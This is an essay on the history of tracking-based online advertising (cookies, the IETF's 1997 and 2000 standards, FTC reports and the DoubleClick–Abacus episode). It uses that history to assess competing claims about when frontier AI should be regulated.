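# Lessons from the late regulation of online advertising for the timing of frontier AI rules

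## Tracking-based advertising and the claims about timing

Behavioural advertising means choosing which advertisements to show people based on records of what they have done online. It grew up around the cookie, a small piece of data that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe pointed out in Digiday's *Lessons for AI from the ad-tech era* that the cookie, invented by engineers in 1994, was not created for advertising. The companies and software that collect the records and buy, sell and place the advertisements are called ad tech. Ad tech now pays for much of what people read, watch and use online for free.

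People on both sides of the debate over when to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cite the history of tracking-based advertising. Those who want regulation soon say that governments acted too late on online tracking and never caught up. Others prefer to wait because hasty rules are hard to remove, and they point to the consent banners that European law brought to websites. Both positions rest on general claims about timing, which are easier to judge once the reader knows what the tracking consists of and who depends on it for income.

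### From a shoe shop to a news site

Suppose a woman looks at a pair of running shoes in an online shop and leaves without buying them. The shop's page contains code from an ad tech company that the shop has hired. When her browser loads the page, this code makes it contact the company's server, which replies with an identifier, say 7f3a91. The browser stores the identifier in a cookie and sends it back whenever it contacts that server again. This is called a third-party cookie because it comes from a company other than the site she is visiting. (The shop also sets its own cookies, for instance to keep track of her basket, but the browser returns those only to the shop.) The third-party cookie holds little more than the identifier. The company records the shoe page, the time, the type of device and her approximate location in its database under 7f3a91.

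An hour later she opens a news site. If its pages carry the same company's code, her browser sends 7f3a91 again, and the company can tell, without needing her name, that the reader is the person who looked at the shoes.

Whether this works depends on the browser's default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Safari and Firefox block third-party cookies by default, but Chrome, the most popular browser, accepts them. Google promised for years to change that, then dropped the plan, according to The Star's *Google could have made the Internet respect your privacy* (2025).

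Over several weeks, the entries that companies record under a person's identifier add up to a profile. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) divides the process into five phases, in which companies collect data, store it, analyse it, disclose it to others and use it to target advertisements. The analysis is largely guesswork. In the paper's example, a company classifies someone who often visits sites about cars and football as a male sports enthusiast, and after booking a flight to Amsterdam, that person may see an advertisement for tickets to watch the local club, Ajax. A browser returns a cookie only to the company that set it, so to share data, companies first match their different identifiers for the same browser. They can then pool what they know or sell it. Data sellers typically charge a fee for every thousand advertisements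 that use their data.

The news site, meanwhile, has an empty space at the top of the article. Its ad server, the software that decides what fills the space, offers it to an ad exchange, a marketplace that runs an auction while the page loads. The exchange sends many potential buyers the page's address, some details of the device and an identifier for the reader. Each buyer's software looks up the identifier and bids. In this example, with invented figures, an insurer's software finds nothing about her and bids $2 per thousand showings, or 0.2 cents for this one. The shoe shop's software finds her visit an hour ago and bids $8 per thousand, or 0.8 cents. The shop wins, and the shoes appear in the space. If she then buys them, code on the shop's payment page records the sale, and the shop credits the advertisement with it.

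Out of the 0.8 of a cent, the firm that runs the buying software takes a fee, the exchange takes a percentage, and a data seller may take a charge. The news site keeps the rest. The US advertisers' association, ANA (2026), put these transaction costs at 27.2% of automated advertising spending in the second quarter of 2026. Only 45.1% of the money bought advertisements that people could see, that were free of fraud, and that ran on sites not built merely to carry advertising. The sample is small, since ANA counted 66 active contributors in the previous quarter, and a small shoe shop may do worse or better.

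One company can also collect at several of these steps. Google sells ad-buying tools to advertisers, runs an exchange (AdX) and supplies publishers with an ad server (DFP). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) reports that a US court found Google had unlawfully tied the exchange to the ad server and used auction rules to favour its own business, causing publishers to overpay.

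The shop depends on the sales, the publisher depends on the auction revenue, and every firm between them depends on recognising the reader. Anyone who wants to remove the identifier has to deal with all of them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in general terms in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what they are and be able to change the technology, and he thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

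His example was the car. In 1908 designers could have changed it with little trouble, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, the effects of lead in petrol or what cars would do to social life. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but change had become very difficult. The difficulty is partly technical, because technologies grow to depend on one another and altering one means altering many. It is also partly political, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, stresses the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

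Collingridge still saw a way to control technology. He gave up on prediction and focused on keeping technologies correctable, or in his word "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. In practice this favours low fixed costs, keeping alternatives available, and building many small installations rather than a few huge ones. He admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

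Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, thinks this admission defeats the advice in its pure form. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so nobody could have decided how much flexibility was worth having. The advice therefore requires some ability to forecast. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the first mass-market cars. That seems right, and it means that anyone who invokes the dilemma has to show how much people knew at the time.

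Collingridge wrote about technologies, but laws can be just as hard to correct. An *entrenched practice* is a business practice that has become hard to change because firms, products and revenue depend on it. The sale of petrol cars became entrenched once filling stations, refineries and suburbs had grown up around it. An *entrenched rule* is a legal or technical rule that stays in force after most of the people concerned acknowledge its faults. The European Union's twice-yearly clock change is an example. The European Parliament voted in 2019 to end it from 2021, but governments could not agree on a replacement and kept changing the clocks.

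An *early rule* is one that governments adopt before the industry that would lose from it has formed, whatever the calendar year. In 1991 the countries of the Antarctic Treaty agreed to ban mining in Antarctica. That ban was early because no company was mining there, even though mining elsewhere was thousands of years old. The US limits on car exhaust of 1970 were late because the car industry was already fully grown.

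People in the debate over AI make four separate claims about timing and often conflate them, though the evidence could support some and refute others.

### Claim 1: practices left unregulated become too costly to change

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser on AI to the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to barring US states from acting on AI for five or ten years. She said a decade of social media had shown that it is "difficult, maybe even impossible, to catch up" with the technology sector once its business models are in place.

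Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders explain more fully how this happened in Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. Advertising became the web's business model more or less by accident, because early users had no easy way to pay small sums and were used to free pages. To sell advertising, platforms had to show that they could reach the right individuals, which rewarded them for collecting ever more data. The firms that grew rich from advertising then used their wealth to block laws. Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to face the same temptations, such as putting paid recommendations into a chatbot's answers, but they think governments still have time to act.

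A recent ruling gives the claim some support. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had found the year before that Google broke antitrust law, ordered changes to its advertising business but refused to break it up, as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quoted her as calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". By Montoya's account, she considered a break-up too complex and too much work for Google, and wanted to avoid disrupting the market. This reasoning is consistent with Collingridge's argument. But she also reasoned that courts do not order sales in cases of unlawful tying, that the government had no buyer lined up, and that AI might unsettle the market anyway. She did require Google to open its tools to rival exchanges, for six years instead of the fifteen that the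 government wanted. The case was about who runs the ad auction, and the ruling did not change whether tracking people is lawful.

Claim 1 would be weaker if an established practice had been changed late at a bearable cost. This has happened outside advertising. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual course with well-understood pollution, provided the environment can recover from the delay. Advocates of control lose the first round or two, then win as the damage grows and engineers show that the remedy works. The survival of a practice is also not enough to support Claim 1, because if nobody seriously tried to change the practice, its survival doesn't show how much changing it would cost.

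### Claim 2: early rules persist even when they are bad

Dean Ball, lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting partly because the wrong rules, adopted too early, could lock a society into a bad arrangement. This argument requires both that rules can misfire and that legislators then leave the faulty ones in place. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that rules often misfire. For example, tariffs meant to help domestic industry can make it less competitive, and a law against online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger. The claim that legislators leave faulty rules in place needs separate evidence.

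There are reasons to expect flawed early rules to persist. Firms that have paid to comply may want their rivals to pay too, some businesses sell compliance, and legislators have little time to fix old laws. Early rules that legislators fixed or repealed within a few years of seeing the fault, or that lapsed because everyone ignored them, would be evidence against the claim. If late rules are just as likely to stay in force after they stop being useful, then persistence is common to legislation in general and is no particular reason to wait.

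One of the worst examples of a bad standard was set late, when leaded petrol was already an established product. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for the company that made the lead additive.

Persistence also cuts both ways, which advocates of waiting tend to pass over. If early rules are hard to remove, good ones are too.

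### Claim 3: waiting produces better-informed rules

ITIF argues that policymakers could not have agreed on how to regulate social media twenty years ago, because they knew less then and still disagree now. It considers predicting AI's effects over the next twenty years just as impossible, and says governments should first identify specific harms. This advice rests on the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development.

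ITIF's main example is hard to reconcile with this claim. The US Congress has had two decades of experience with online data collection and has still not passed a general privacy law, which ITIF thinks it should have done years ago. The deadlock is over whether individuals may sue, whether the federal law should override state laws (pre-emption), and whether companies must get users' consent before tracking them (opt-in) or may track them until they object (opt-out). More facts about cookies would not settle these disputes, which are about who should bear the costs and who should hold the power.

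Claim 3 would fail where late rules repeated mistakes that people already understood, or where officials had the essential facts early and waiting added little. The second possibility is more common than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, and as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". The article also describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found a reason to doubt that knowledge simply accumulates, which is that political pressure favours optimistic readings of uncertain evidence where people profit from a resource. A legislature that waits may get better data but also face an industry with the money to dispute it.

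### Claim 4: defaults and enforcement matter more than dates

If the woman in the shoe example does nothing, a law that forbids tracking without her consent means the shop's software finds no entry for her and bids no more than the insurer, whereas under a law that only lets her object, everything happens as before. On this view, the choice between opt-in and opt-out, together with the chance that a company will be penalized for breaking the rule, explains more than the year the rule passed. Even opt-in may be weaker than it sounds, since many people click "I agree" to any statement on the web, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes.

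*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this to AI. Where regulation has stifled progress, they blame faulty design or the lack of any rule, and they praise the EU's AI Act for provisions that can adapt, such as supervised test environments for new systems. They hold only part of claim 4, because they also cite Collingridge as a reason to act early. Yet in their historical cases, aviation and drugs, the rules worked even though the industries were already big businesses when the rules tightened. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada ran a 1-in-25,000 risk of a fatal crash on each departure, and in recent years the risk in the United States or the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. US drug law began to require rigorous clinical trials after thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 babies. Better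 aircraft must account for some of the gain in air safety, and it took a disaster to tighten drug law, but both cases are still evidence against claim 1.

Evidence against claim 4 would be a pair of rules with similar defaults and similar enforcement, adopted at different stages of an industry's growth, where the early one worked and the late one did not. Another objection is that the date may determine the design. Perhaps legislators can impose a protective default only while no industry exists to fight it, and afterwards have to settle for disclosure and a right to object. Timing would then matter a great deal, even if the default directly caused the rule's success. Testing this objection requires looking at how each rule got its default and who could have opposed it.

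## The cookie standard of 1997 that browsers ignored

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body of engineers that writes the Internet's technical standards, produced the earliest rule against tracking people across websites. It began work in December 1995, when almost nobody was selling ads based on such tracking. By the time the IETF published the rule in February 1997, one company had placed tens of millions of tracking cookies. The rule told browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the two leading browsers, continued to allow them by default.

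### Netscape's cookie

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, handles every page request as if it were the visitor's first. An online shop using only HTTP cannot tell that the person trying to pay is the one who put a book in the basket a minute ago. The Taipei Times (2001) reported that Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, set out to fix this in June 1994. His solution was the cookie, which Netscape's first public browser supported when it was released that September.

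Montulli did think about privacy. He rejected a simpler design, a single permanent number for each browser that every site could read, because it would have let anyone follow a person around the web. With cookies, each site issues its own number. But the browser accepted cookies without telling the user. The design also let any company that supplied an image for a page set its own cookie, which made third-party cookies possible. Montulli admitted to Kihn (2019), in *Lou Montulli the man who invented the browser cookie*, that he had missed this problem.

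In December 1995, Koen Holtman, a Dutch computer scientist, warned that companies could agree to use one cookie across a network of sites and track people with it. "Someone is bound to try this trick," he wrote, and he expected bad publicity for the whole web once people found out.

Holtman was writing to an IETF group that wanted a single standard way for websites to remember visitors. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the subgroup in charge, which grew to eight people, including Montulli. Kristol had his own proposal, simpler than Netscape's, in which a browser would return data only to the exact server that had sent it. The subgroup liked the idea of starting fresh but soon gave it up, because Netscape's cookies were already in wide use and any new mechanism would have had to wait for browsers and servers to adopt it. Fifteen months after its release, the basic design was already hard to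 displace, but the default still looked easy to change.

### Fourteen months

The subgroup meant to finish in January 1996. Netscape had promised a first draft, but the one that arrived late that month was too badly written to use, so Kristol wrote another in February. The subgroup barely knew that advertising networks existed, although DoubleClick, soon to be one of the largest, had incorporated in January.

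The February draft contained the rule on third-party cookies, largely in Holtman's wording. It required browsers to refuse to accept or return cookies in requests that users could not foresee. Someone who clicks on a link to a news site, for example, expects the browser to contact that site but has no reason to expect it to contact an advertising company as well. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted the ban, as long as it was off by default. Kristol (1997) later explained to the group's mailing list that third-party cookies remained possible but users had to opt in. Holtman had persuaded the subgroup that Europeans in particular would object to silent tracking, and a European directive of October 1995 already called for informed consent before companies collected personal data.

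Kristol presented the draft at an IETF meeting in March. Technical details, such as the order in which a browser should return several cookies, took until late April to settle, and then almost nobody commented for six weeks. On 10 June the working group's chair, Larry Masinter of Xerox, called for final comments. DoubleClick first came up in the discussions that month. By mid-July Kristol (1996), in *cookies and privacy*, had told a security mailing list that the draft would forbid what DoubleClick did. On 23 July, seven months after the subgroup had started, Masinter sent the essentially finished text to the IETF's steering group for approval.

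Approval and publication took another seven. When the steering group invited comments in August, a participant named Paul Grand objected that the default would keep sites from using outside firms for advertising and so hurt commerce on the web. Kristol replied that users should decide, a member of the steering group agreed with him, and the exchange ended there. Nothing happened for two months. In mid-October the steering group asked for stricter wording. The draft allowed browser makers to argue that users could foresee hidden requests by reading a page's source code, which few people would ever do. Small revisions filled November, the steering group approved the text on 2 December, and the document then waited eleven weeks for publication. It came out on 18 February 1997 as RFC 2109. (RFC stands for "request for comments", the IETF's label for its published documents.)

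The delay also created a technical problem. Internet Explorer had barely existed in December 1995, and the subgroup designed its improved cookies around the way Netscape's browser read them. By early 1997 Microsoft's browser had 20 to 30% of the market, and it read cookies differently. Holtman had discovered this in October 1996 by sending both browsers a cookie called "xx" with some of the new labels, including a maximum age. Netscape's browser returned "xx" and its value, but Microsoft's returned the maximum age as if that were the cookie. A shop using the new format would have lost track of many customers' baskets, so RFC 2109 needed rewriting on the day it appeared. This reopened the discussion just as the advertising networks noticed the rule.

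### What the advertising networks objected to

Coale (1997) reported in *DoubleClick Tries to Force Hand into Cookie Jar*, a Wired News article, that DoubleClick had issued over 40 million cookies in little more than a year of operation. The company argued that if the group could reopen the text for Microsoft, it could reopen it for DoubleClick.

DoubleClick's chief technology officer, Dwight Merriman (1997), argued on the mailing list on 13 March that switching third-party cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because 99% of people would never change the setting. Advertising networks used the cookies to count how many different people saw an advertisement, to limit how often each person saw it, and to match advertisements to interests. The largest sites could still do all this with their own cookies, but small sites relied on networks and would lose out. Merriman also disputed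 that third parties were a separate danger, since no image appears on a page without the site's permission and a trustworthy site would choose trustworthy partners. Among other alternatives, he suggested leaving the cookies on and having the browser show a notice when one arrived.

Yaron Goland (1997) of Microsoft doubted that the rule would protect anyone. He argued that a network could give each site a small program that passed visitors' requests on to the network through the site's own server. Tracking would continue, and small sites would pay about twice as much per transaction. Brian Behlendorf (1997) also wanted the rule removed, and he challenged the others to show that removing it would reduce privacy. He had started the public discussion in 1995 by proposing an identifier under the user's control.

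Marc Hedlund, a defender of the rule, sensibly replied that if it gave no protection because networks could use something other than cookies, it did them no harm either. Merriman told Coale that DoubleClick could keep the same functions, but only with significant work, such as distributing software to all its sites and embedding identification numbers in web addresses. He was worried about the business and had every reason to make the work sound difficult. Even so, he was describing an engineering job at a company just over a year old, which suggests that the change was still manageable in early 1997.

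The rule also did not restrict advertising itself. Ad networks relied on tracking people only to choose advertisements, not to deliver them. Without third-party cookies, a network could still have shown an advertisement for running shoes on a sports page.

People at web companies disagreed about the default. Josh Cohen, an engineer at Netscape, defended it in a message that Foteos Macrides (1997) reposted later that year. Stressing that these were his personal views, Cohen called tracking across sites a loophole that gave advertisers something no other medium offered. On the other side, Steve Madere of the website Deja News, whom Ted Hardie (1997) quoted on the list, expected advertising to pay for most useful services on the web. EPIC's *Net Users Urge Standards Group to Protect Privacy* (1997), a letter that consumer and civil liberties groups published in April, supported RFC 2109.

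The working group kept the default. Some members had little patience with latecomers. Holtman (1997) told one that the process had been open and that the call for final comments had closed months before. Kristol was later more sympathetic. The networks had not known that the IETF was writing a standard that affected them, and he wondered whether his group should have told them.

### Why Netscape and Microsoft left the cookies on

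Anyone may help write IETF standards, but the IETF cannot make companies follow them. "There's no Internet police," Kristol told the Taipei Times. In July 1996 he had conceded that companies could get around the rules, and he was counting on what he called "policing by public exposure," in which users would notice violations and complain. But browsers accepted cookies without telling users, so most users saw no violations to complain about. In 2001 the measurement firm WebSideStory found that people rejected fewer than 1% of cookies over more than a billion page views. Some users may not have minded cookies, but the figure fits Merriman's prediction that hardly anyone would change the setting.

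Kristol thought the browser makers were acting in their financial interest. Netscape and Microsoft both gave browsers away to win users while they sold server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted income from advertising, and most advertising networks wanted to target people. Blocking third-party cookies would have pleased users but annoyed the businesses that paid the browser makers. Montulli recalled in Kihn's interview that Netscape had planned to give the browser away, but companies paid for it anyway, and Netscape came to depend on that income until competition from Microsoft forced it to make the browser free. This complicates Kristol's explanation a little, but the explanation mostly holds because these buyers were businesses too.

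Browser makers had other reasons to ignore the standard. Montulli told the Taipei Times that it required companies to start over, when he had hoped for gradual improvements. He disliked third-party cookies, but Kihn reports that in 1996 he alone decided that Netscape's browser would not block them by default, though Netscape added a setting that let users refuse them. Microsoft tried something similar in a test version of its browser in 2000, and Directions on Microsoft's *IE Patch Highlights Privacy Efforts* (2000) reported that advertisers attacked it. Microsoft then backed off.

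Kesan (2004) compared how different kinds of institution write software and found that some respond mainly to their members and others mainly to outside influences, such as economic ones. The cookie standard passed from the first kind to the second. Engineers who answered to one another could agree on a strict default, but it would reach users only if companies with customers chose to ship it.

### Certified cookies and RFC 2965

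On 14 March 1997 Dan Jaye (1997) of Engage, another advertising technology company, tried to satisfy both sides by suggesting that browsers accept third-party cookies only from senders with a certificate. In the version he worked out that spring, the certificate would state who the sender was and how it used the information, and independent agencies would check that the sender complied. Users would tell the browser once which uses they accepted, and it would accept or reject cookies accordingly. In his first message, Jaye suggested that browsers reject third-party cookies by default, except those from companies certified as collecting only anonymous data. That would have kept the IETF's rule in form but exempted much of the industry, since the networks insisted that their profiles were anonymous.

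Jaye published a draft in May, and the group decided to treat certified cookies as an addition to the standard. They never became part of it, and in 2001 Kristol still described them as something that might help in the future. By 28 May 1997, Netscape and other companies had announced their own privacy plan, which was meant to still let marketers target people. Masinter (1997) sent the news to the list that day with the comment that "marketing has won over in the cookies battle".

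By August 1997 the group was repeating the same arguments. Kristol took out the section on third-party cookies so that the group could settle the technical questions, and put it back in February 1998. To his surprise, nobody objected. The steering group, whose membership had partly changed, then delayed the text for more than two years because it wanted stronger privacy guidance. RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, with third-party cookies still off by default.

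It had little chance of adoption. To avoid the clash with Internet Explorer, the new cookies travelled in a separate line of each message. Sites would have had to send both kinds for years for almost no gain, and browser makers had no reason to support the new kind while few sites sent it. The major companies largely ignored the standard, and the IETF later declared both RFCs obsolete (SuikaWiki, *HTTP State Management Mechanism*). In July 2026 editors at Apple and Google were still revising the standard's successor. Van Kesteren and Hofmann acknowledge in *Cookies* (2026) that cookies have many old flaws that weaken security and privacy.

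### A known harm and a voluntary rule

The episode counts against the claim that waiting produces better-informed rules (Claim 3). Holtman described the harm a month before DoubleClick incorporated. When people asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. Three years later, DoubleClick's plan to combine its records with a database of catalogue shoppers showed that the worry was real. The engineers could foresee the harm without market data because the way browsers load images made it possible.

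Someone who favours waiting could fairly object that drawing a general lesson from Holtman is hindsight, since people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. The engineers also got important things wrong. They expected browser makers to respect European views on privacy, and Kristol expected public complaints to keep companies in line. A few more years of evidence about how companies and users behaved would have corrected these mistakes, but by then the industry would have been larger.

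Kristol concluded that timing matters, and the dates partly support him. His group drafted RFC 2109 early, but it was late by the time it appeared. For several months in 1996, people understood the problem and could still have fixed it easily, a combination Collingridge considered rare. Kristol's other main lesson, to involve everyone with a stake, is hard to combine with speed. If Microsoft and the advertising networks had been involved earlier, they would have seen the incompatibility and the threat to their business sooner, but they could also have argued over the default while the group was still choosing it.

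Browser makers would probably have ignored the cookie standard even if it had been approved sooner. In July 1996 Netscape was still the main company to persuade, and its representative was co-writing the text. A month earlier Montulli (1996) had sided with Holtman against a proposal to let a site list other sites that could share its cookies, because he did not want to make it "trivially easy" to get around the privacy rules. This shows some goodwill, but it is easier to oppose a feature nobody uses yet than to switch off one that customers want. Netscape was already selling to businesses, and that same year Montulli decided to leave third-party cookies on. Quicker approval might have avoided the clash with Internet Explorer, but it would not have given Netscape a reason to comply.

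That makes the case weak evidence for the claim that unregulated practices become too hard to change (Claim 1). Nobody with the power to compel the browser makers tried, and some of them later chose to block third-party cookies. The case is better evidence for the part of Claim 4 about enforcement. RFC 2109 had a strict default, which the advertising networks failed to get removed even after they had organised, but it made no difference while compliance was voluntary. The case also somewhat supports the objection that timing shapes the default, since Kristol's group chose opt-in when no advertising network was taking part in its discussions.

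The 1997 standard lapsed without ever taking hold, which counts against the claim that early rules persist even when they are bad (Claim 2). It is weak evidence about legislation, though, because no company had paid to comply and no official had to repeal anything. By contrast, Chrome still uses the default that Montulli chose for Netscape in 1996.

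## US self-regulation and the privacy law the FTC asked for in 2000

The engineers who wrote the cookie standard, RFC 2109, had no power to enforce it, and in 1997 the US government, which could have required companies to follow it, chose to leave online privacy to them. On 1 July, less than five months after the standard appeared, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for business on the Internet. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who directed the work, called the policy a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

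The Framework argued that private companies had driven the Internet's growth and that their business models changed too fast for legislators. It said a rule would probably be out of date before it took effect, especially if it named a particular technology, and would raise prices in the meantime. For privacy, the administration relied on notice and choice, in which companies disclose their data practices and users accept or decline them. President Clinton issued a directive telling federal agencies to encourage self-regulation (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The administration promised that if industry could not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy".

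In a passage on trade, Magaziner's group came close to Collingridge's argument. It urged countries to agree quickly to keep the Internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The group did not apply this reasoning to business practices such as tracking.

### Counting privacy policies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, checked whether self-regulation was working. Its five commissioners judged websites by four principles from the 1970s: notice, choice, access (letting people see and correct the data a company holds on them) and security.

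In March 1998, 40 FTC staff spent two weeks reviewing more than 1,400 websites. Of the 674 commercial sites in the main sample, 92% collected personal information, only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The commissioners put off a decision about adults but asked Congress for a law to protect children, which it passed within months. By July 1999 far more sites had posted notices, and the FTC announced that a majority of the commissioners had concluded that a law was "not appropriate at this time", though Commissioner Sheila Anthony thought it might be time for one.

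A new survey early in 2000 changed the majority's mind. The figures below come from the FTC's Senate testimony *Privacy Online* (2000) and the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*.

| Share of US commercial sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement about privacy, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any statement about privacy, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
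| Statements on all four principles, random sample | – | 10% | 20% |
| Statements on all four principles, busiest sites | – | 22% | 42% |

Nearly every site now said something about privacy, but few covered all four principles. Only 8% of the random sample displayed a seal from a private programme that checked companies' privacy practices. In May 2000 three of the five commissioners asked Congress for a law requiring commercial sites that collected identifying information to follow all four principles. An agency, presumably the FTC, would write the details.

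Orson Swindle called the majority's report "embarrassingly flawed". He pointed out that the 2000 survey had applied a stricter test than the 1999 survey, and that on the closest comparable measure, the share of sites covering all four principles had risen to 25% in the random sample and 57% among the busiest sites. His colleagues had not estimated what a law would cost. They also complained that self-regulation could not ensure that every company followed the industry's leaders, but no self-regulation has ever met that standard.

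He was right about the comparison, and the missing cost estimate was a gap. But even by his figures, three-quarters of ordinary sites fell short. The survey also gave sites credit for security if they only said they took steps to provide it, so neither side knew how well companies protected their users.

Thomas Leary, the other commissioner outside the majority, did want a law, but one requiring little beyond clear notice. In a statement to the Senate, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he argued that customers need to know what they are agreeing to beforehand because personal information cannot be recalled once it has spread. Informed customers can then take their business to companies whose practices suit them. Leary was wary of a legal right to choose because of cases like the supermarket discount card, where a shopper who withholds data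 has no obvious claim to the discount. He also wanted the same rules to apply to physical shops, which collected much of the same information.

His argument works better for a bookshop than for an advertising network. The reader of a news site chooses the site but has usually never heard of the company that places the ads on it. Leary recognised that profiling was unusual in this way and thought the need for disclosure there was especially strong.

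### DoubleClick and the catalogue shoppers

While the FTC was counting privacy policies, DoubleClick was preparing to add names to its records of Internet users. In June 1999 it agreed to buy Abacus Direct, which pooled the customer records of more than 1,050 catalogue companies and other direct marketers. Abacus had 88 million buyer profiles, compiled from over 2 billion purchases. DoubleClick had about 100 million profiles of Internet users, identified by cookie numbers. Its privacy policies of 1997 and 1998 had promised that these users "remain completely anonymous".

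EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Injunction, Request for Investigation and for Other Relief*, which the privacy group filed with the FTC in February 2000, describes how this promise changed. In June 1999 DoubleClick revised the policy to say that it might match the two sets of records. When it completed the purchase that November, the company announced a combined database.

Suppose the woman who looked at running shoes, known to DoubleClick only as 7f3a91, now orders something from a site in the Abacus alliance and types in her name and address. Abacus uses a code to match these to her cookie. Her name, her catalogue purchases and most of what DoubleClick has recorded under 7f3a91 can then go into one file. That file can include the pages she read when DoubleClick was still promising anonymity.

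DoubleClick said it would give people notice and let them opt out. But the opt-out was on DoubleClick's own website, which few people had any reason to visit. The search engine AltaVista, which accounted for nearly a fifth of DoubleClick's revenue, did not name the company in its privacy policy.

State attorneys general soon started asking questions, business partners moved away, and by March the share price had dropped 20%, according to ClickZ's *DoubleClick's Double Edge*. On 2 March, three weeks after the complaint, chief executive Kevin O'Connor said he had "made a mistake". Parker (2000), in *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan*, reported that he pledged not to link people's names to their browsing until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards.

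The largest advertising network on the web changed course in three weeks without a law or a court order. It gave up very little existing income, however, because the combined database had barely started and its actual business, tracking people under cookie numbers, carried on.

### The Network Advertising Initiative and its opt-out

The standards O'Connor was waiting for came soon. Eight advertising networks, including DoubleClick and Engage, had formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in November 1999 and were negotiating principles with the FTC and the Commerce Department. World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* reports that consumer groups had no part in the talks until seven senators complained. Some of the groups then saw a mock-up on 19 July 2000, eight days before the final text came out.

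The principles, as the FTC summarised them, set different defaults for different data:

- A network could track people under a cookie number until they opted out, provided the site they were visiting disclosed this in its privacy policy.
- It could attach names to browsing records it collected in future, again until people opted out, if a prominent notice appeared where they typed in their details.
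- It needed opt-in consent to attach names to browsing records it already held.

Members also promised not to build profiles from identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters or sexual behaviour. They agreed to accept outside enforcement or publish audits. DoubleClick could therefore still carry out its plan with future data. The woman in the example would have had to notice the warning on the order form and object.

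DoubleClick's opt-out was a blank cookie that replaced the user's identifying number. People who cleared their cookies to avoid tracking therefore also deleted the opt-out, and the network could assign them a new number on the next page they visited.

All five commissioners praised the principles, but four still wanted some legislation as a "backstop". *Online Profiling*, the FTC's July 2000 report, gives the reasons. NAI members made up over 90% of the industry by revenue and advertisements served, but only a law could bind the other 10%, new companies, and members who quit. The networks also could not require notices from websites they had no contract with. Leary voted for the report but again wanted the law to focus on notice. Swindle dissented. He objected that, a few weeks after the industry had offered a solution, his colleagues wanted to burden all of it because of a 10% they could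 "neither define nor identify".

The FTC asked for a fairly mild law. Companies that followed approved industry principles would have counted as complying, and the commissioners saw a good case for approving the NAI's. Those principles allowed tracking until the user objected, so Congress could have passed the whole proposal without changing that default. The law would have made offering an opt-out compulsory across the industry and given an agency the power to enforce it.

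The law the FTC asked for in 2000 would not have been an early rule either. US online advertising revenue had already grown from $301 million in 1996 to $4.62 billion in 1999, according to the first part of the FTC's *Online Profiling* report (2000). Kristol's engineers had settled on opt-in before the networks got involved. Four years later the networks drafted the principles themselves, which were mostly opt-out. Regulators and engineers might have chosen differently whatever the date, but the contrast supports the objection to Claim 4 that the date can determine the default.

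### Why Congress did not pass a law

The FTC's request had limited support in Congress and the Clinton administration. At a Senate hearing on 25 May 2000, five Democrats and the Republican Conrad Burns backed new legislation. The committee's chairman, John McCain, complained that Yahoo users had to get through eight pages and 167 sentences to protect their privacy. But John Kerry doubted that Congress could regulate something that was changing so fast, and John Ashcroft opposed any new law. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* said that the proposal might be too much for an election year and that the administration had distanced itself from it. Commerce Secretary William Daley questioned the need for new laws, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. The administration had promised to reconsider if self-regulation fell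 short, but after the FTC found that it had, the White House asked only for stronger rules on financial privacy.

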